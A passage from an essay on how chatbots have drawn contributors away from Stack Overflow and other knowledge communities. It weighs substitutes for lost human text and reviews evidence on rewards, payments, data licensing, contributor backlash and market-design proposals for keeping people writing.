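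Records of private sessions with a model lack review by an independent expert. On Stack Overflow, a stranger might point out that an accepted fix creates a security hole. In a private session, a user who doesn't notice the hole leaves a record that looks like a success. Much of the text in these records also comes from the model itself, so training on them without further checks brings back the problem of models learning from model output.

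Developers can also pay experts to write new material. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far less on data than on computing, and expected that to reverse if data became scarce. Paid experts can explain a known problem as well as any volunteer, and probably more consistently. But they are a poor substitute for the forum in revealing problems nobody had thought to ask about, because someone must run into an obscure error before anyone can commission an explanation of it.

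People write documentation and public code whether or not anyone uses a forum. Both show how a tool should work and how others have used it, and a model can look them up when answering a question instead of learning them during training. But they rarely record what went wrong. A finished program doesn't usually include the approaches its author abandoned, and a manual can't cover every combination of products a company might run.

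For programming, the strongest substitute is synthetic data that a computer can check. A model writes many solutions to a task, runs them, and keeps those that pass the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this method for mathematics, programming and formal reasoning. The worry about model collapse applies much less here, because the test results come from outside the model. The method can also cover new software, since a model can install a newly released library, try things, and learn from the errors. However, a passing test is weak evidence that code is easy to maintain or suits a company's private systems, and the method only works where there is a task with a reliable test.

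Checking is harder outside such fields. No program can test whether travel advice is right. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes having models verify synthetic data themselves. That might help a model discard its own mistakes, but it can't supply new facts, such as the closure of a mountain hut last summer. So the text missing from Stack Overflow is easier to replace than most, and the fourth premise of Burtch's argument, that nothing else fills the gap, is weakest in programming, where he measured the decline.

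### Better models, missing text

Models have become much better at coding since the Communications of the ACM column's remark about a peak. In early 2024, chatbots mostly supplied snippets of code that a programmer pasted in and tested. Coding agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Vincent and Pham wrote in 2026 that people could carry out many ideas that had been out of reach six months earlier.

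The column limited its remark to what models could produce "based on such publicly available data", and some of the later gains came from other sources, such as training on tasks with checkable results. It was still a poor forecast, because it attributed the supposed peak to GPT's own text contaminating the training data, and contamination has since grown while models have improved.

These gains don't disprove the claim that models would be even better with more human text. Suppose a model scores 40 on a programming test in 2024 and its successor scores 90 in 2026. If people had kept posting, the successor might have scored 91, or it might still have scored 90, and the 50-point gain doesn't show which. Vincent and Pham warn against concluding from better models that community data no longer matters, and add that some of the harm may not have appeared yet.

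Researchers could answer this question by training two otherwise identical models, one with recent question-and-answer threads and one without, and testing both on software released after the threads became scarce. Comparing how existing models perform on old and new software would not isolate the effect, because a model may do worse on a new library if less code uses it or if it came out after training ended, even if more threads would not have helped. The model collapse experiments don't isolate the effect either, because they vary the amount of synthetic text, not the supply of new human answers.

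## Can payment, licences or community design keep people contributing?

Several of Burtch's own experiments show that recognition and small payments get people to write more. But the best-tested rewards work on people who answer questions, and Stack Overflow is short of people who ask them. Data licences pay the platform, and that alone doesn't give volunteers a reason to write.

### Where the knowledge goes instead

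An AI developer might find other training data and lose nothing when a forum dies. Vincent and Pham argue that the public could still lose, because solutions that programmers once posted in a public archive now go to the companies that run coding agents.

Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once but its owner can keep others out. Vincent and Pham describe today's AI tools as subsidised club goods, since companies offer some of them at a loss. They call the arrangement a "quasi-enclosure" of the commons. The public still gets value back through the models, but a company could end the subsidy at any time. For example, it might drop its $200-a-month consumer plan and sell only $100,000-a-month packages to managers who want to replace their workers.

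Vincent and Pham separate how much effort people put into producing knowledge from where the results end up. They think effort may be rising, because people who only ever read Stack Overflow now leave a useful record each time they work with an agent. But the share of results that reaches the public has fallen. A remedy could therefore increase effort without making any more knowledge public, as would happen if AI companies hired thousands of experts to write private training data.

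Vincent and Pham largely accept the objection that most people are better off with the new arrangement, since most users would get more from a coding agent than from a raw copy of Stack Exchange's data. But they worry that this benefit is insecure, because a company can withdraw its service, while people can keep a copy of public data. Competition offers some protection, since a single company that raised its prices sharply would lose customers to its rivals, but it would help little if all the companies stopped selling at a loss. Vincent and Pham propose rules that let users export and share their own records, and public funding for the computers that run models.

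In a July 2026 white paper, Open Future and Wikimedia's Swiss association warned that Wikipedia is becoming a "dark commons", an invisible base for commercial systems. They argued that Wikipedia's main contribution has always been both free text and the open process in which editors check sources and negotiate what an article should say. People who get the text through a chatbot can't take part in that process there, a loss that cheap access would not repair.

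Open Future also suggests that AI companies could give communities information in return, such as what users ask and which answers they rate badly. For Stack Overflow, this may be the most direct remedy, because it would bring some of the missing questions back to people who could answer them.

### Do social ties protect a community?

Burtch's first remedy is to make communities more sociable. He and his co-authors based it on Reddit's programming forums, which showed no decline while Stack Overflow shrank. They concluded in a Communications of the ACM column that "a robust social fabric will be crucial" to the survival of online knowledge communities.

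Comparing Reddit with Stack Overflow is weak evidence that social ties keep people contributing, because the sites differ in many other ways. Redditors also post news, opinions and jokes, which a chatbot doesn't replace, and Stack Overflow was already in decline. Either difference could explain the gap, and no statistical method can separate these differences from the effect of social ties with only one site on each side. A better test would add social features to randomly chosen forums, then compare how many people kept posting there and on the other forums.

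A more sociable site might keep more members but also produce a worse archive. Stack Overflow's archive is useful to readers and AI developers partly because it contains so little small talk. The column leaves to future research the question of how a site could encourage social interaction while keeping its answers good and easy to find.

### What rewards can do

Burtch has better evidence on rewards because he tested them in experiments. Over two months, he, Qinglai He, Yili Hong and Dokyun Lee anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award, which users could buy for one another, to 905 randomly chosen posts. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022) reports that recipients then posted more often and at greater length, and that newcomers responded most. An earlier version by Burtch, He and colleagues, *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019),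 reports a 6.6% rise in the probability of posting and a 95.3% increase in length.

Recipients also started writing posts more like the one that had won the award. The researchers first called recognition "a double-edged sword" for this reason, but in the published paper they judged the overall result desirable because the newcomers who responded most also tended to write the most novel posts.

These numbers are hard to apply to Stack Overflow. The participants were posting their own fiction in a creative-writing group, according to Bauer College of Business' *How Do We Manage the Crowd?* (2021). Someone who shares a story presumably wants readers' approval, whereas someone who explains a database error may have other reasons. Platforms also don't always keep rewards that work. Reddit removed Gold and its other awards in September 2023, then brought awards back in May 2024 after users asked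 for them, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024).

Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, tested recognition on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT had drawn people away. The experiment covered 12,182 people, most of whom had written only a few answers. Jiang gave a random group one anonymous up-vote each, worth 10 reputation points, on a recent answer. This made them about 15% more likely than the control group to answer again. The difference lasted at least four months, and the later answers were no worse.

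Reputation points bring recognition, but they also unlock privileges such as editing rights. To separate the two motives, Jiang fitted a model of people's decisions to the experimental data. Removing the desire for recognition from the model cut the share of people willing to contribute to 26% of its usual level, while removing the privileges cut it to 84%. This is stronger evidence than anything in Burtch's own data for his claim that a shrinking audience discourages answerers, since each lost reader is one fewer person to vote. It is still indirect, because Jiang's experiment added a vote rather than removing readers.

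The up-vote had no significant effect on whether people asked questions, so recognition could slow the loss of answerers without replacing the questions that people now ask chatbots. A 15% improvement is also small compared with the 99% fall in questions since November 2022.

Burtch has also tested payment. Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms*, worked with a Chinese retailer of children's clothes. They divided 2,000 recent customers at random into five groups and sent four of the groups different text messages:

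| Text message | Reviews written | Length compared with a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Similar |
| Plain request for a review | 27 | – |
| Request, with a coupon worth about $1.50 | 73 | Similar |
| Request, noting that 3,786 other buyers had written reviews last month | 41 | Longer |
| Request with both the coupon and the note | 70 | Longer |

The coupon got more people to write reviews, and the note about other buyers got people to write longer ones. Using both together produced more reviews and longer ones. The note's effect on the number of reviews is less certain, since a rise from 27 to 41 could be chance.

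A declining forum would struggle to copy the note, which is the free half of this method. The note worked because it cited a number that was both large and true, and a message that 969 people asked a question last month would mainly show programmers that most others have left. Payment has a newer problem, since people can have a chatbot write the answers they are paid for. The site would have to check answers before paying, and volunteers used to do much of that checking for free.

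Employers can also reward contributors. In *Estimating Career Benefits from Online Community Leadership* (2025), Forderer and Burtch studied people who stood for election as Stack Exchange moderators between 2010 and 2020. They followed the candidates' careers before and after the votes and also, in effect, compared narrow winners with narrow losers. Winning raised the chance of changing jobs within two years by 4.7 to 12.3 percentage points, and there were signs of higher salaries.

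Few people become moderators, so this reward can't sustain a whole site. It may also stop motivating people once they find a new job. *What Makes Geeks Tick?* found that Stack Overflow users cut the activity that earns reputation by 23.7% after finding one. A platform also can't provide career benefits by itself, because they depend on employers continuing to value what people do there. Those benefits will probably shrink as people leave the site.

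### Chatbots inside the community

Burtch also proposes putting the chatbot where people already talk to each other. In the 2024 slides, Burtch and colleagues point to the image generator Midjourney, whose users typed their requests in shared chat rooms on Discord and could see each other's work. They also suggest a company's chatbot could recommend colleagues who know about the subject of a question. In July 2023, Stack Overflow announced its own chatbot, OverflowAI.

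Burtch and his co-authors doubted that this would do much for an open website, because its users can always go to another chatbot. They expected it to work better on a company's internal forum if the company also banned outside chatbots. In their column, they suggested that the bans employers such as Samsung had introduced to protect confidential data might also keep colleagues sharing knowledge. But they had doubts about this too, since news reports indicated that employees were using ChatGPT anyway.

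Burtch's more promising version of the remedy would protect learning inside companies, but even if everyone obeyed the ban, it would not increase the public supply of text. Internal forums are private, so programmers elsewhere can't read them and AI developers can't train on them.

### Selling the archive

Platforms can earn money from what volunteers wrote even as the volunteers leave. Stack Overflow's revenue rose 17% to $115 million in the year to March 2025, helped by deals with OpenAI and Google, according to the IEA, a free-market think tank in London. The site's traffic fell 40% in the same year. In February 2024, as it prepared to sell shares, Reddit disclosed data contracts worth $203 million, including one with Google for $60 million a year. AI licensing brought Reddit $35 million in the second quarter of 2025.

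Burtch warned that falling contributions may undermine licensing deals with AI companies. An AI company needs to copy old threads only once, so its later payments mostly buy convenient access to new ones.

This should give a platform a reason to spend some of its licence income on new contributions. The IEA considers the incentive weak, because the income comes from selling existing content, though it notes that Stack Overflow has begun exploring payments to contributors. A tenth of the company's $115 million would provide nearly $1,000 for each new question at the September 2026 rate, but only about $9 if questions returned to their November 2022 level, which is too little to bring back that many contributors.

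In February 2026 Stack Overflow and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched a pay-per-crawl system, which charges AI companies each time their bots fetch a page. Owners of small websites might benefit most, since they can't negotiate their own deals with AI companies. A related standard, Really Simple Licensing, lets website owners state their terms in a form that bots can read. More than 1,500 media organisations had endorsed it by December 2025, but no major AI company had signed up by early 2026. The IEA says this is mainly because nobody can reliably tell who is copying a page. Neither system by itself pays the person who wrote the page.

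### How contributors react

Volunteers have often objected when a platform sells their work or changes the rules around it. In 2023 Reddit began charging for access to its programming interface, partly to make AI companies pay for users' posts. The charges also threatened moderation and accessibility tools that volunteers had built on the free interface, and moderators went on strike. Burtch and his co-authors wrote in their column that the change "only made matters worse" by driving contributors away, and asked whether Reddit should share the revenue.

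*AI Didn't Start the Fire*, by Yiwei Wu's team, examines the strike on Stack Exchange the same year, using 2,070 messages and interviews with 14 community members. According to a summary by Kinneret Gordon (2026) of the Wikimedia Foundation, the company's policy on language models set off the strike, but relations had been deteriorating for years because the company disregarded the community's role in running the sites.

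Burtch returned to the problem in a 2025 Harvard Business Review article written with Chrysanthos Dellarocas. According to Boston University's *How to Monetize Volunteer-Driven Platforms* (2025), they advised platforms to balance business goals with genuine recognition and support for volunteers. This advice fits Burtch's experiments, but the Stack Exchange strikers wanted a say in decisions, which awards and thanks don't provide.

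One of the article's examples is the Huffington Post, a news site that relied on unpaid writers until the internet company AOL bought it. *The commercialization of volunteer contributions in digital platforms* (Lee, 2025) found that the purchase significantly reduced submissions, particularly from unpaid contributors. Lee attributes the drop to a sense that the site had violated the community's norms, rather than to the sale itself.

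People may contribute less when a platform offers their work for AI training. In August 2020 the photography site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos that companies could use in this way. Contributors were not paid and couldn't opt out. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared the 8,298 contributors in the dataset with 3,754 others whose photos met the same criteria but were not included. Those in the dataset went on to upload about 1.1 fewer photos a month than predicted from the comparison group, a fall of 38%. By May 2023, about 4.5% of their accounts had disappeared, compared with 3.8% in the other group. Photographers with professional equipment reduced their uploads more than amateurs did.

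The exact size of the fall is doubtful because contributors in the dataset had been uploading about three photos a month beforehand and the others about one. If everyone had cut back by a third for some unrelated reason, the first group would have lost one photo a month and the second a third of a photo, and the method would have counted the difference as an effect of the dataset. Peukert and colleagues also found a fall when they used logarithms, which reduce this problem, so the evidence for a fall is stronger than the evidence that it was 38%.

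The photographers did not cut back on Instagram, which suggests that they were withdrawing from Unsplash rather than giving up photography. Programmers may react less strongly, since few of them sell their answers for a living. But the case shows how a platform can discourage new contributions by giving away the work people have already shared.

### Can better markets help?

In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) argue that a law making AI companies pay for training data would not be enough to solve the problem. In their model, many creators choose how much effort to put into their work, and a single AI company buys the work and combines it. If the company can use everything for free, creators earn nothing and stop creating. If it must pay, creators still put in too little effort, and the total quality of their work is exactly half of what would be best for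 society.

Farboodi and colleagues give two reasons. The AI company can set the price because creators have no other buyer. Creators' work also overlaps, so anyone who sells an explanation of a common Python error also sells part of what everyone else knows about it. A company that has bought nine such explanations will pay very little for the tenth.

The first reason alone can produce the half. Suppose, for example, that work of quality *k* costs its creator *k*²/2 and is worth *vk* to the company. The best quality for society is *k* = *v*, where a little more quality would cost as much as it is worth. A creator offered a price *p* per unit of quality stops at *k* = *p*, so the company pays *k*² in total. Its profit, *vk* − *k*², is highest at *k* = *v*/2. Overlap between creators then lowers *v*, and the price falls with it. In practice several AI companies buy data, so the shortfall may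 be smaller.

The model also predicts that, compared with what would be best for society, highly original creators will reduce their effort by nearly half, while creators whose work resembles everyone else's will hardly reduce theirs. A low price does the most damage to original work because that work deserves the most effort. On a programming forum, this would discourage people from explaining rare errors, and those explanations are the ones most needed to train AI models.

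Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains collectively for creators, much as the licensing bodies ASCAP and BMI do for musicians. It would set a minimum price and charge AI companies a low fee for each unit of data, plus a large fixed fee for access. It would withhold a small part of what creators earn from use of their work to fund a bonus for original work. They warn that most creators produce ordinary work and could vote to abolish the bonus. The design is preliminary, and for now they assume that the intermediary knows how original each person's work is and what it cost to make.

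The model fits professional writers and artists better than volunteers. It predicts that nobody creates anything at a price of zero, yet Stack Overflow's users answered questions for years without pay. Payment would have to add to their existing motives without displacing them, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Burtch's coupons brought in more reviews, and these were no shorter than usual. But the 2018 paper also cites a study of the retailer Best Buy, where customers wrote more reviews, but shorter ones on average, after it began rewarding them with points.
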